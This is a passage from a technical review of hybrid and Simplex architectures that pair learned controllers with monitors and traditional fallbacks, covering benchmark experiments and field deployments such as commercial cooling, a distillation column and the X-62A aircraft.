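If two controllers each fail in one dangerous situation in 1,000, they would fail together in one in a million if their failures were independent, but the actual rate may be far higher. The separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment also failed together more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Rushby explain that some situations are harder than others, so when the first controller fails, the situation is more likely to be a hard one, and the second is more likely to fail too.

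Suppose 99% of situations are easy and neither controller ever fails in them, while in the other 1% each fails one time in ten. Each controller then has an overall failure probability of 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Both fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the product. This is so even though their failures are independent within each kind of situation. In general,

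$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \text{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two controllers' failure probabilities in a given situation. The covariance is positive when both tend to find the same situations hard. Testing each controller separately doesn't reveal it.

For a hybrid, $p_{\text{fail}}$ must therefore be the fallback's failure rate in the situations where the AI controller got into trouble, which may be far higher than its failure rate in ordinary driving. The last row of the table shows that most of the benefit is lost if the fallback fails in half of those situations.

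Littlewood and Rushby find one case in which multiplication is valid. Suppose channel A is complex and fails with probability $p_A$ per demand, while channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it would never fail in operation. Let $p_B$ now be the probability that B is imperfect. They assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, and show that

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

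Perfection is a property of B as a whole. A failure of A may indicate that the current demand is hard, but if $p_B$ is known, it adds no information about whether B has a flaw. A's failure on a demand is therefore independent of whether B is flawed, although failures of A and B on the same demand are not independent.

This bound still excludes causes that affect both channels, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a term $C$ for these and suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible, cautious value. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are both 1 in 1,000, their product is 1 in 1,000,000, and adding $C$ gives 1.1 in 100,000. Shared causes then account for about nine tenths of the bound, so improving either channel would barely lower it.

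They also adapt the bound to a monitor that watches a running controller. The monitor greatly reduces the risk even if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it could ever miss a failure. When false alarms have serious consequences, the chance that the monitor could ever raise one must be much lower, perhaps 1 in a million. That chance can be higher if the monitor raises no false alarms in testing, because the tests show that false alarms would be rare even if the monitor had a flaw.

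To apply the bound to a Simplex system, an engineer would have to treat the monitor and the fallback together as channel B, since a fault in either can prevent a recovery. The cruise-control monitor is a single inequality, so a claim of perfection is conceivable if the braking and lead-car assumptions hold. The figure would express confidence in the design but wouldn't predict how often individual cars fail, because any design flaw would be present in every car with that software.

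Some monitors are themselves neural networks. Nesti and colleagues mention networks that learn to estimate the recoverable region, and advise certifying them before use. Such a monitor is too complex for its designers to plausibly claim it is perfect, so they would need to measure how often the AI controller, the monitor and the fallback fail together.

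## Experiments on hybrid controllers

In theory, a hybrid controller is as safe as its fallback if the monitor always switches in time. Song and colleagues built several hybrids from the controllers in their benchmark and concluded that strategic switching between traditional and AI controllers is promising and can improve performance significantly. Most of their hybrids were harder to break than the traditional controllers, but in every system the best AI controller alone was at least as hard to break as any hybrid. In later experiments, one hybrid balanced safety and performance better than either of its controllers, and another did worse than both of its controllers.

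### How Song and colleagues combined controllers

The experiment covers cruise control, fuel control, the chemical reactor and the water tank. For each system, Song and colleagues built four hybrids from the same pair of controllers:

- Fast random switching picks one of the two controllers at random every 0.1 seconds.
- Slow random switching does the same once a second.
- Averaging sends the plant the mean of the two commands.
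- Scenario switching follows a rule written for the plant, based on which controller had done better in which conditions.

The file names in the *Replication Package* show that the averaging hybrid for cruise control combines the built-in MPC controller with the DDPG controller. The fuel-control hybrids also use DDPG, and the reactor hybrids combine MPC and TD3. The water-tank hybrids combine two AI controllers, DDPG and TD3, because the group expected the poor PID controller to worsen any combination. They therefore provide no evidence about combining AI and traditional controllers.

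None of these hybrids is a Simplex architecture. The scenario switch has no proven recoverable region, and neither controller is a fallback chosen for its safety.

### What the searches found

Song and colleagues tested the hybrids with the same four solvers as before, again making 30 attempts with each. The table gives the highest number of successful attempts by any one solver, because one solver that reliably finds violations is enough to show that a controller is unsafe.

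| System | Traditional | Best AI | Scenario switch | Averaging | Random, 0.1 s | Random, 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 16 | 1 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Chemical reactor | 30 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Fuel control | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Water tank | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scenario switch did better than the traditional controller in all four systems. It tied with the best AI controller in two and did worse than it in the other two. Based on these search results alone, the best choice would be to use the AI controller by itself.

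The improvement on cruise control is also uncertain. With 30 attempts each, a difference between 16 and 11 could easily be chance, but the reactor's drop from 30 to 11 is too large to be chance.

Song and colleagues write that the scenario switch outperformed the other two methods in most cases, and they recommend it, but it failed most often in the searches. Across all four solvers and all four systems, it failed in 38 of 480 attempts, compared with 7 for averaging and 2 for fast random switching. A rule that uses the plant's state should at least do better than random switching, but on this measure it did worse.

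The recommendation must therefore rest on the tests with random inputs. In those tests, the cruise-control scenario switch had a low average error, and the scenario and averaging hybrids for the water tank did much better than the random hybrids. These results appear only as rescaled radar charts, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

The choice of systems also gave the hybrids almost no chance to improve safety. No solver had made the AI controllers for fuel control, the reactor or the water tank fail, so a hybrid could at best match their safety. A hybrid is most useful when the AI controller usually performs well but sometimes fails badly. For example, on a simulated atomic force microscope, a learned controller kept deviations up to four times smaller than a PID controller did, but it occasionally lost control despite extensive training.

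Automatic parking would have been a more revealing test, but Song and colleagues did not build a hybrid controller for it. Both of its AI controllers failed in all 120 attempts, while its MPC controller never failed. A hybrid would have shown whether a good traditional controller can compensate for an unsafe AI controller.

### The rule for the cruise-control car

The cruise-control switch compares the gap to the lead car with a threshold. According to the group, the DDPG controller drives when the gap is above the threshold and the MPC controller when it is below. The group reasons that DDPG gives more weight to distance and MPC has a smaller average error.

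The switching rule seems to be the wrong way round for safety. Attention to distance matters most when the gap is short, but the rule then switches to the controller that the solvers broke more often. The results fit this explanation. The CMA-ES solver broke the MPC controller in 16 attempts and the hybrid in 11, but it never broke the DDPG controller. The switching itself could also have caused the violations. Running the same searches with the rule reversed would help separate the two explanations.

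A threshold on the gap alone also does not account for the car's speed. A gap of 50 metres is 12 metres more than the safe distance at 20 m/s, but 2 metres less than the safe distance at 30 m/s. A rule based on the margin over the safe distance would distinguish these two cases.

Similarly, the reactor's scenario switch did not do particularly well on any measure, and the group suggests that its switching logic may have been unsuitable.

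### Why slow random switching did badly

Fuel control gives the clearest evidence that switching can cause failures. The two Breach solvers found no violations in 60 attempts on the traditional controller and 60 on the DDPG controller. When the system switched at random between the two controllers once a second, the solvers found a violation in 59 of 60 attempts, but they found none when it switched every 0.1 seconds.

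According to switching theory, two controllers that each work alone can fail when they alternate at an intermediate rate, while very fast switching behaves roughly like an average of the two. These results fit that pattern, and fast random switching and averaging had similar results in all four systems.

Song and colleagues attribute the failures to long intervals between random choices, which they say can make the control logic inconsistent. The integral term in the traditional fuel controller may be part of the cause. If it keeps growing while the neural network is active, the traditional controller's first command after a switch can be far too large. Engineers usually prevent this by making the idle controller follow the active one's commands, so that it takes over from the same value. The result might have been better if the group had done this.

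On the reactor, slow switching may have done badly simply because it left a weak controller in charge for long stretches. The solvers broke the slow-switching hybrid in 90 of 120 attempts, compared with 118 for the MPC controller alone. If both controllers are equally likely at each choice, MPC has a 91% chance of being in control for at least three seconds in a row during a 30-second run with slow switching. With fast switching, its chance of being in control for even one full second in a row is about 13%.

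Random switching also complicates the search. If each simulation draws a new random sequence, the same input can pass once and fail the next time, so a different result may not be due to the solver's change to the input. If the sequence is fixed, the result applies only to that sequence. The exact failure rates for the random hybrids therefore deserve less weight than the large difference in results between the two switching speeds.

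### A monitor that predicts danger

Xie and colleagues tested a more deliberate kind of switching on cruise control, fuel control and the reactor with their tool Mosaic, which uses its simplified map of the system as a monitor. Every five seconds, the monitor repeats the calculation that guides Mosaic's searches to find the probability of entering an unsafe cell within the next ten steps. If this probability exceeds 80%, the traditional controller takes over. Otherwise, the AI controller stays active.

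They ran each system on 100 random inputs and measured the share of time steps that met a safety requirement and the share that met a performance requirement. For the car, safety means keeping the safe distance, and performance means staying within 0.2 of the target speed. For fuel control, the deviation from the reference ratio must stay within 2% for safety and 1.6% for performance. In the table, "supervised" controllers are networks trained to imitate recorded control data, and all figures are percentages.

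| AI controller | Safety, AI alone | Safety, hybrid | Performance, AI alone | Performance, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, DDPG | 98.8 | 98.8 | 29.3 | 31.3 |
| Cruise, SAC | 93.0 | 95.6 | 93.9 | 94.4 |
| Cruise, TD3 | 85.4 | 92.4 | 94.2 | 96.1 |
| Cruise, supervised, 3 layers | 51.1 | 97.5 | 91.0 | 63.6 |
| Cruise, supervised, 4 layers | 53.1 | 97.3 | 81.6 | 69.2 |
| Fuel, supervised, 3 layers | 84.5 | 75.9 | 77.0 | 66.6 |
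| Fuel, supervised, 4 layers | 78.6 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 60.4 |
| Reactor, DDPG | 83.6 | 100 | 69.9 | 100 |
| Reactor, TD3 | 100 | 100 | 96.4 | 100 |

Safety and performance both rose in three cases. Xie and colleagues count five, but they include the cruise DDPG and reactor TD3 controllers, for which safety stayed the same.

A hybrid also has to be compared with the traditional controller. For cruise control, MPC alone scored 97.4% on safety and 64.8% on performance. The SAC hybrid was less than two percentage points below MPC on safety and about 30 points above it on performance. It also did better than the SAC controller alone on both measures. This is good evidence for switching, because neither controller alone came close to this combination of safety and performance.

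Combining the three-layer supervised network with MPC raised its safety from 51.1% to 97.5%, but the hybrid's scores are almost the same as those of MPC alone, with slightly lower performance. The hybrid therefore offers no advantage over MPC alone, probably because the monitor left MPC in charge most of the time.

In fuel control, the traditional controller scored 71.8% on safety and 61.4% on performance, worse than both networks. Xie and colleagues conclude that switching to a worse controller can't improve safety. That explains why the three-layer hybrid scored between its network and the traditional controller. The four-layer hybrid, however, scored lower than both of its controllers on both measures. It was only one or two percentage points below the traditional controller, which could be chance, but fuel control is also the plant where slow random switching created violations that neither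 controller had alone.

A better map would probably not have helped in fuel control, where the map labelled 99.99% of the tested states correctly as safe or unsafe, compared with 86% in cruise control. Switching can do harm even with an accurate monitor if the fallback is worse than the controller it replaces.

### How much safety the monitor provides

The safety scores give the share of time steps without a violation, whereas a hard safety requirement allows no violation at any moment. A score of 97.5% over 50 seconds means the car was too close for about 1.2 seconds per run on average. Xie and colleagues don't give the share of runs without any violation, so their results can't be compared directly with the benchmark's hard-safety scores.

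The five-second interval between checks is also long for a car, because the AI controller could accelerate at its maximum of 2 m/s² until the next check. In that worst case, by the margin formula for a Simplex monitor, a car closing at 10 m/s on a lead car at constant speed would need 131 metres to spare, compared with 7.3 metres if the monitor checked every 0.1 seconds. If the ten prediction steps are the car's usual 0.1 seconds each, the monitor also predicts only one second ahead, leaving the last four seconds before its next check unexamined.

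With an 80% threshold, the monitor leaves the AI controller in charge even when the map gives a 75% chance of reaching an unsafe cell. A lower threshold would catch more dangers but also cause more needless switches. The experiment used only one threshold, so it doesn't show which would best balance these effects.

Checking more often might take too much computing time. Xie and colleagues describe the time spent on safety queries as negligible, at about 0.1 seconds on average compared with about 36 seconds for a simulation. But a controller must finish its work within one control period, which is 0.1 seconds for the cruise-control car. If the average is for one query, the monitor would use the whole period. If it covers all the queries in a run, there would be time for more frequent checks.

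### Ensembles of AI controllers

*SIEGE* (2023) describes a way to combine several AI controllers without a traditional one. The method trains them with different algorithms and reward functions so that each is good at different requirements, then merges their commands. Its *Replication Package* covers cruise control, fuel control, lane keeping and parking from the nine-system benchmark, and one other system.

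Like Mosaic, SIEGE builds a simplified model from simulation data. The model predicts how well each proposed command would satisfy each requirement. The project's page *Ensemble Strategies* sets out six ways of choosing the final command:

| Strategy | Final command |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | The mean of the commands in the group with the most votes, where similar commands form a group |
| Averaging | The mean of all commands |
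| Top-1 prediction | The command with the highest total predicted score |
| Top-k prediction | The mean of the k commands with the highest totals |
| Coordinator | The command of the AI controller that another DRL network selects |
| Coordinator with prediction | The same, but the selecting network also receives the predicted scores |

Majority voting reduces the risk that opposite commands cancel out. If two controllers steer left and one steers right, voting discards the rightward command and averages the other two.

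The top-1 strategy rejects any command with a negative predicted score for any requirement, then chooses the remaining command with the highest total score. Suppose command A has predicted scores of 6 for distance and 0.1 for speed, while command B has 2 for each. The strategy chooses A because its total is 6.1 and B's is 4, although A almost breaks the speed requirement. Ranking commands by their lowest score would favour B. The simplified model's largest errors are much greater than its average error, and an error of 0.2 would be enough to turn A's predicted pass into a violation.

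The coordinator learns when to use each controller. Its reward gives all requirements equal weight and subtracts a large penalty for any violation. The group had tried the same kind of reward for individual controllers, but couldn't train one that handled all the requirements well. Choosing among a few trained controllers may be easier to learn than computing a command from scratch. However, a coordinator can't help when every controller outputs an unsafe command, and controllers trained in the same simulator may well fail in the same situations.

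According to *Ensemble Strategies*, the ensembles did better than individual controllers, the predictions improved the ensembles, and the coordinators did best on the most important requirements in every system. The parking result is especially interesting because the AI controllers in the earlier benchmark did so badly there. But the ranking compares AI controllers only with one another, so it is no reason to prefer an ensemble to the MPC controller for parking, in which no search found a failure.

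### Correcting a command instead of switching

A hybrid controller needs a good fallback, and fuel control shows that one isn't always available. *MORTAR* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2024) proposes a method that keeps using the AI controller and changes only the commands that look unsafe. The method treats the controller as a black box, so it also works with a network that engineers can't inspect or retrain.

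The method trains a small neural network, $M$, to estimate the robustness value of a run from the current state and the proposed command. To get enough failed runs for training, Wang and colleagues add random noise to the AI controller's commands. They label every state and command in a run with the robustness value of the whole run. This labelling is crude because if a car drives safely for 49 seconds and breaks its safe distance in the 50th, all its earlier commands count as bad too.

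While the machine is running, a command $a$ passes if its estimated score reaches a threshold $\psi_{\text{thres}}$. Otherwise, the method looks for a correction $p$ that solves

$$\min_p\,\bigl(M(s,a+p)-\psi_{\max}\bigr)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \psi_{\text{thres}}\le M(s,a+p)\le\psi_{\max},\quad A_{\min}\le a+p\le A_{\max}$$

Here $s$ is the plant's state, and $\psi_{\max}$ is two standard deviations above the average score in the training data. The method aims for this value instead of the highest possible score because the safest command may prevent the machine from doing its job, as in the extreme case of a car that never moves.

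Suppose that in some state the estimated score of an acceleration $a$ is $0.5-0.4a$, the threshold is 0.2 and the target is 0.9. An acceleration of 0.75 m/s² scores 0.2 and passes unchanged. An acceleration of 0.76 m/s² scores slightly less, so the exact solution changes it to −1 m/s², which scores 0.9. A difference of 0.01 m/s² in the AI controller's command therefore changes the result from acceleration to braking. The smallest sufficient correction would give 0.75 m/s² and a smoother ride, but a smaller safety margin. If the solver stops before it reaches the exact solution, the jump is smaller.

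The limits on the corrected command can also exclude commands that are rare in the training data, which a controller needs most in emergencies. Wang and colleagues keep the corrected command within two standard deviations of the average command in that data. If the average were 0.2 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.6 m/s², the corrected command could never brake harder than 1 m/s², although the cruise-control car can brake at 3 m/s². The noise added during training widens the range, but how much depends on the strength of the noise.

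Wang and colleagues tested the method with ten DRL controllers on five systems and eight safety requirements, in more than 300 runs. They report that it raised the share of tasks completed within the safety requirements and beat a common method for correcting commands in safe reinforcement learning. Because they compared it with another correction method, the experiment can't show whether correcting a command works better than switching to a traditional controller.

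### Simplex on physical machines

In the laboratory, Nesti and colleagues built Simplex architectures for a Furuta pendulum (a pole on a rotating arm that the controller has to keep upright) and a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner.

For the pendulum's monitor, the engineers computed an ellipsoidal recoverable region. For the rover's monitor, they set a safety envelope, which can limit the rover's speed, position or distance from obstacles, because it is difficult to write equations that cover every dangerous situation.

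An envelope protects a system only if its limits are consistent with each other. For example, a rover travelling at 1 m/s that can brake at 0.5 m/s² needs 1 metre to stop. A rule that intervenes 0.8 metres from an obstacle would act too late, even if the rover had obeyed its speed limit throughout. The limits therefore depend on the same braking assumptions as a proof, but engineers can choose the limits without stating those assumptions.

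Nesti and colleagues report that the architecture handled unsafe behaviour by the AI components on both machines. Their experiments also involve timing, which the simulated benchmarks leave out. On a real machine, a correct command can arrive too late. Graphics processors make neural networks faster on average, but the delay varies. The monitor in this design can switch to the fallback after a missed deadline, as it would after any other fault.

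The pendulum experiment provides less evidence about whether a hybrid is worth building. As Nesti and colleagues acknowledge, keeping the pendulum upright doesn't strictly require a neural network, and engineers could use the fallback controller all the time. The experiment tests the rescue mechanism but not the benefit of having the network. The rover experiment is closer to the intended use because neural networks are well suited to interpreting camera images.

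### Training with the fallback in place

Another advantage of the architecture, according to Nesti and colleagues, is that engineers can train or fine-tune a neural controller on the real machine while the fallback protects the machine. They also cite Phan and colleagues (2020), who designed the Neural Simplex architecture, on integrating reinforcement-learning components safely.

Training this way could make the network depend on its fallback. For example, the reward might favour speed while the fallback brakes whenever the car gets too close to the one ahead. The network can then learn to accelerate towards the lead car, because it earns the reward for speed and never experiences a crash. The car is then dangerous if engineers later remove the fallback.

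Even with the fallback, such a network makes the hybrid less reliable. The basic hybrid in the earlier invented example has a violation about once every 25,100 hours. If training made its AI controller get into danger ten times as often, and nothing else changed, the hybrid would have one about every 3,200 hours.

Designers can discourage a network from depending on the fallback by subtracting a penalty from the reward each time the fallback takes over, though a large penalty may make the network too cautious. To measure dependence, they can test the trained network in simulation with the fallback switched off and compare its violations with those of a network trained without a fallback. Leaving the fallback on during the test would hide the difference.

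### Comparing hand-written, learned and proof-based rules

Hand-written rules, such as the cruise-control threshold and the rover's envelope, are quick to compute and easy to inspect. For example, a reader can see from a one-line description that a rule puts the more easily broken controller in charge at close range. But a rule works well only if the engineer correctly judges when each controller does well, and the poor results for the reactor suggest that this can be hard.

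Learned rules can account for combinations of conditions that no engineer thought of. On cruise control, Mosaic's monitor used with the SAC controller balanced safety and performance better than either SAC or MPC did alone, and SIEGE's coordinators ranked above simpler ways of combining the same controllers. However, because learned rules base their predictions on past simulations, they may be least accurate in rare states, where the monitor matters most.

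A proof-based rule, like the pendulum's ellipsoid, is the only kind that guarantees safety, as long as the premises of the Simplex argument hold. It reduces performance when the proven region is smaller than the region that is actually safe, because the fallback then takes over in states that were still safe. The rule also needs equations that cover the dangerous situations, which is why the same engineers used an envelope for the rover.

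Needless switches are the least studied part of the comparison. Neither Song and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues report how often their hybrids switched, or how many of those switches were unnecessary. The fuel-control results give a rough indication. With the three-layer network, the hybrid's safety and performance scores were both about two thirds of the way from the network's scores to the traditional controller's. If the hybrid's scores simply reflect the time each controller spent in charge, the traditional controller, which was the worse of the two, ran the plant for about two thirds of the time.

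In simulation, engineers can directly count the switches that were needless or harmful. At each switch, they can copy the state of the plant and run it twice with the same input, once with the fallback and once with the AI controller still in charge. The switch was needless if the AI controller meets the requirement, and harmful if the AI controller meets it but the fallback does not.

Testing all three kinds of switching rule on the same plant, with the same pair of controllers, would show how much safety each adds and what drawbacks it has. The comparison should include each controller alone and the fast random switch, because the random switch was harder to make fail in the benchmark than the hand-written rule. Parking would be a good first test, because a switching rule that worked there would make a visible difference.

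## Systems in use and the models engineers build

Learned controllers have run a few real machines, some for months. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials at two sites by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a building controls supplier. Yokogawa (2023), a maker of industrial control systems, reports that its AI ran a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for almost a year. AI has also flown the X-62A, a US Air Force fighter jet modified for experiments, on test flights since December 2022.

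| | Commercial cooling | Distillation column | X-62A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Tuned rule-based controller, on alternate days | Operators setting valves by hand | None published |
| Duration | Three months at each site | 35 days, then most of a year | Short test campaigns since 2022 |
| Measured gain | 9% and 13% less energy | 40% less steam | Dogfight results are classified |
| What the AI commands | Temperatures, flows, and the number of pumps and cooling towers in use | Two valves | The aircraft's manoeuvres |
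| What takes over | The rule-based controller | The plant's normal control system | Automatic stabilisation, then a pilot |

### Cooling at two commercial sites

A chiller plant makes cold water for air conditioning. Hand-written rules normally decide which machines run and at what settings. The learned controller, BCOOLER, chose new settings every five minutes from 50 sensor readings and other measurements:

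1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met all 59 limits on its commands.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 quantities that had to stay within limits, such as water temperatures.
3. It discarded combinations that the networks predicted would break a limit, and allowed a wider margin where the networks disagreed.
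4. It usually chose the combination with the best predicted energy use, but 5% of the time it tried a promising one that the networks were less sure about.

Unlike the DRL controllers in the nine-system benchmark, BCOOLER checked its limits at every step, as MPC does, but it used learned predictions instead of a physical model. Luo and colleagues decided against a network that outputs commands directly, partly because making its outputs meet so many limits would have been hard. They also left the number of running chillers to hand-written rules, because a chiller must stay on or off for two hours after each change.

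The comparison is fairer than most because BCOOLER and the rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. The analysis excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. Engineers had also tuned the rules before the trial, so the gain over an ordinary plant may be larger than 9% or 13%.

However, the researchers retrained BCOOLER every day and fixed its software during the trials, so the results apply to a controller under constant expert attention. The trials took place between the hot and cold seasons, and BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and at high demand, so its savings over a full year might be smaller. Luo and colleagues give no margin of error for either figure.

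The trials also revealed problems that may not appear when training in a simulator. Settings had rarely changed under the old rules, so networks trained on the plant's records learned to ignore the settings and predict energy use from the other measurements. Their average error was low, but they were useless for choosing a command. In response, Luo and colleagues selected the networks' inputs more carefully and trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had about ten times as much data from the old rules. They also tested whether each network's predictions changed with the settings as engineers would expect.

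One of BCOOLER's energy savings came from a miscalibrated sensor. A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor used to check the 45°F limit on the water supply, so BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F, which satisfied the limit and saved energy. But if the supply sensor was faulty, the water was too warm. If the chiller's sensor was faulty, recalibrating it would have made the same setting break the limit until BCOOLER adapted.

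Control returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by too much or found no permitted command. Staff could also stop it at any time, and only a person could switch it back on. Under switching theory, it is also better to switch to the fallback quickly and switch back slowly. But the rules were not a proven safe controller, since they broke the limits about as often as BCOOLER did, and some limits were too tight for either to meet. Luo and colleagues don't report how often control switched from BCOOLER to the rules.

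*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes this work as two live field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's earlier data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the controller may have used predictive control instead. Luo and colleagues call the data-centre algorithm reinforcement learning and describe BCOOLER's as similar. The disagreement is partly about labels, since BCOOLER works by searching over predictions.

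### A distillation column in routine use

The column in Yokkaichi, Japan, separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's engineers had tried and failed to automate two of its valves with conventional methods because changes in the weather disturbed the column too much. Operators therefore set the valves by hand. The AI controller now adjusts both valves to keep the liquid level steady and to use as much waste heat as possible in place of steam.

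The algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, is a form of reinforcement learning that approximates its control rule with kernel functions instead of a deep neural network. The case is therefore evidence about reinforcement learning, and only indirectly about neural controllers.

Yokogawa introduced the controller in stages. It first learned on a simulated plant, then suggested valve settings that operators entered themselves, and finally controlled the valves directly. During the first 35 days, in January and February 2022, operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

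The 40% saving is in the steam used to maintain the liquid level, not in the whole plant's consumption. It is measured against manual control, and the announcement describes no adjustment for weather or production. The AI controller did a job that the plant's existing automation could not do, but the result doesn't show whether a newly designed MPC controller could have done it too.

Yokogawa's two accounts also seem to conflict on how well the controller copes with change. The 2023 announcement states that the same control model remained usable after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. The later account describes a new, more stable version that began work after the shutdown in April 2022. Unless these were different shutdowns, engineers changed the model as well as the plant.

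Yokogawa reports no problems in the 840-hour field test. By the 3/n rule, that many hours without a failure show only that failures occur less than about once every 280 hours, or 12 days. A full year without failures would extend that interval to about four months. One plant employee nevertheless puts the controller's reliability at 100%.

ENEOS Materials, which owns the plant, formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa's later, undated account describes it as still in routine use. If something goes wrong, staff can stop the AI and return to the normal control system, and separate safety equipment protects the plant. Since the normal system had never controlled these two valves on its own, operators would presumably have to set them by hand again.

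### AI pilots on the X-62A

AI agents first flew the X-62A from 1 to 16 December 2022, on 12 test flights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. In 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against F-16s flown by human pilots. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Several companies supplied the AI agents, and Shield AI states in *Autonomy for the World* that it trained its own with reinforcement learning.

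Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the AI consistently beat human pilots in simulation. But those simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, and engineers had to add them before the live flights. A win rate from simulations without structural limits is weak evidence of how well the same controller could fight in a real aircraft. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon research agency that ran the dogfighting programme, found some differences between simulated and live results, but no major problems.

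According to The Air Current, the X-62A has a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits and that engineers first proved in the late 1990s. When the aircraft gets close to a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The pilots can also disconnect the AI themselves. Kohler reports that they never had to do so in the dogfights, but that record doesn't include automatic trips.

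Some experiments put a second switching system behind the first. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a planned test in which a neural network flies one aircraft in formation with another. The network has its own monitor and fallback for avoiding collisions, and the aircraft's safety trips are the second system.

This protection speeds up development. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, engineers could change an AI agent after one flight and fly the new version within hours, without new airworthiness problems. Simplex architectures have the same advantage.

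In April 2026 the X-62A flew 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). The AI used live infrared data to intercept a real T-38 jet, whereas earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data. Even if every attempt succeeded, 27 successes can't rule out a failure rate of 10%. In the same month, engineers tested stricter rules for keeping AI agents within operating limits, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports. The next upgrade will add a radar and more computing power. The X-62A still flies with test pilots who can disengage the AI (The Aviationist, 2026).

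### Blending in a safe manoeuvre

The safety trips take control away completely. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on the X-62A in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\,\max(0,\,h)}$$

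The software finds $h$ by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the present state and taking the smallest safety margin along the way, including a check that the turn can be completed. The constant $\beta$ sets how early the system intervenes. If $h$ is in feet and $\beta$ is 0.01, the backup has less than 1% of the control at a margin of 500 feet, 37% at 100 feet, and all of it at zero. Blended commands can cancel each other out, but here the backup always has full control before the aircraft leaves the safe region.

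A human pilot flew the tests and deliberately tried to break the limits on altitude, position and load factor (the g-force on the aircraft). Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points over five flights, but in the load-factor test the measured force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. In their mathematical model, the load factor follows the command with a delay and never overshoots, so limiting the command should have kept the load factor within its limits, but the real aircraft did overshoot.

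An excess this small was harmless in the test, but it would violate a hard safety requirement. It also clearly shows that a guarantee that holds in the model can fail slightly on the machine. The tests provide no direct evidence about AI pilots, although Singletary and colleagues also designed the system to supervise them.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a fallback for fighter aircraft, has been in use for years, though with human pilots. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The pilot can override it.

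The system waits until the last instant because an earlier pull-up would interrupt legitimate low flying. Air Combat Command's design rules for the system include activating only when the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground. Most hybrid controllers in published experiments have no comparable rule against needless switches.

Lockheed Martin says the automatic ground collision avoidance system, installed on more than 600 F-16s, has saved 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. Neither count is dated, so the present total may be higher. Popular Science reports that in two cases in 2020, the pilots had lost consciousness and the system began to pull up at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet. Both pilots woke during the manoeuvre and helped to complete it.

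These rescues are strong evidence that a simple, well-understood fallback can save a machine whose main controller has stopped working. Estimating the fallback's failure rate also requires a count of the crashes it failed to prevent. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Even if the system had never missed one, 12 rescues would only show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 22%. Confirming 98% in the same way would take about 150 rescues without a miss. The number of needless pull-ups also matters, because each one carries some risk.

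An aircraft flown by an AI might also be harder to rescue than one whose human pilot is unconscious. A network trained to win dogfights could push the aircraft towards its limits far more often than human pilots do, and into states they rarely reach. In the falsification competition, one tool crashed a simulated F-16 despite its conventional collision-avoidance software, so this kind of fallback needs testing from such states.

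### What field reports leave out

None of these reports describes a randomised comparison. The cooling trials come closest, because alternating days exposed both controllers to similar weather.

The organisations that built or bought the controllers also wrote most of the accounts. Companies have much more reason to announce a success than a failure, so the published results can show a benefit where none exists. Suppose ten plants try an AI controller that saves nothing on average, and chance variation in weather and demand gives the measured savings a standard deviation of 8%. The best of the ten plants will then show a saving of about 12% on average. Luo and colleagues reduce this problem by reporting both of their trial sites, but those sites were not a random sample of buildings.

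Human supervision makes the failure rate harder to measure. If an operator takes over before anything goes wrong, engineers can't tell from the record whether the AI controller would have recovered. The most useful missing figure in all three cases is the number of handovers, with the reason for each. Engineers could then replay the moments before each handover in simulation to estimate how many were necessary.

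### Limits in 62 Simulink models

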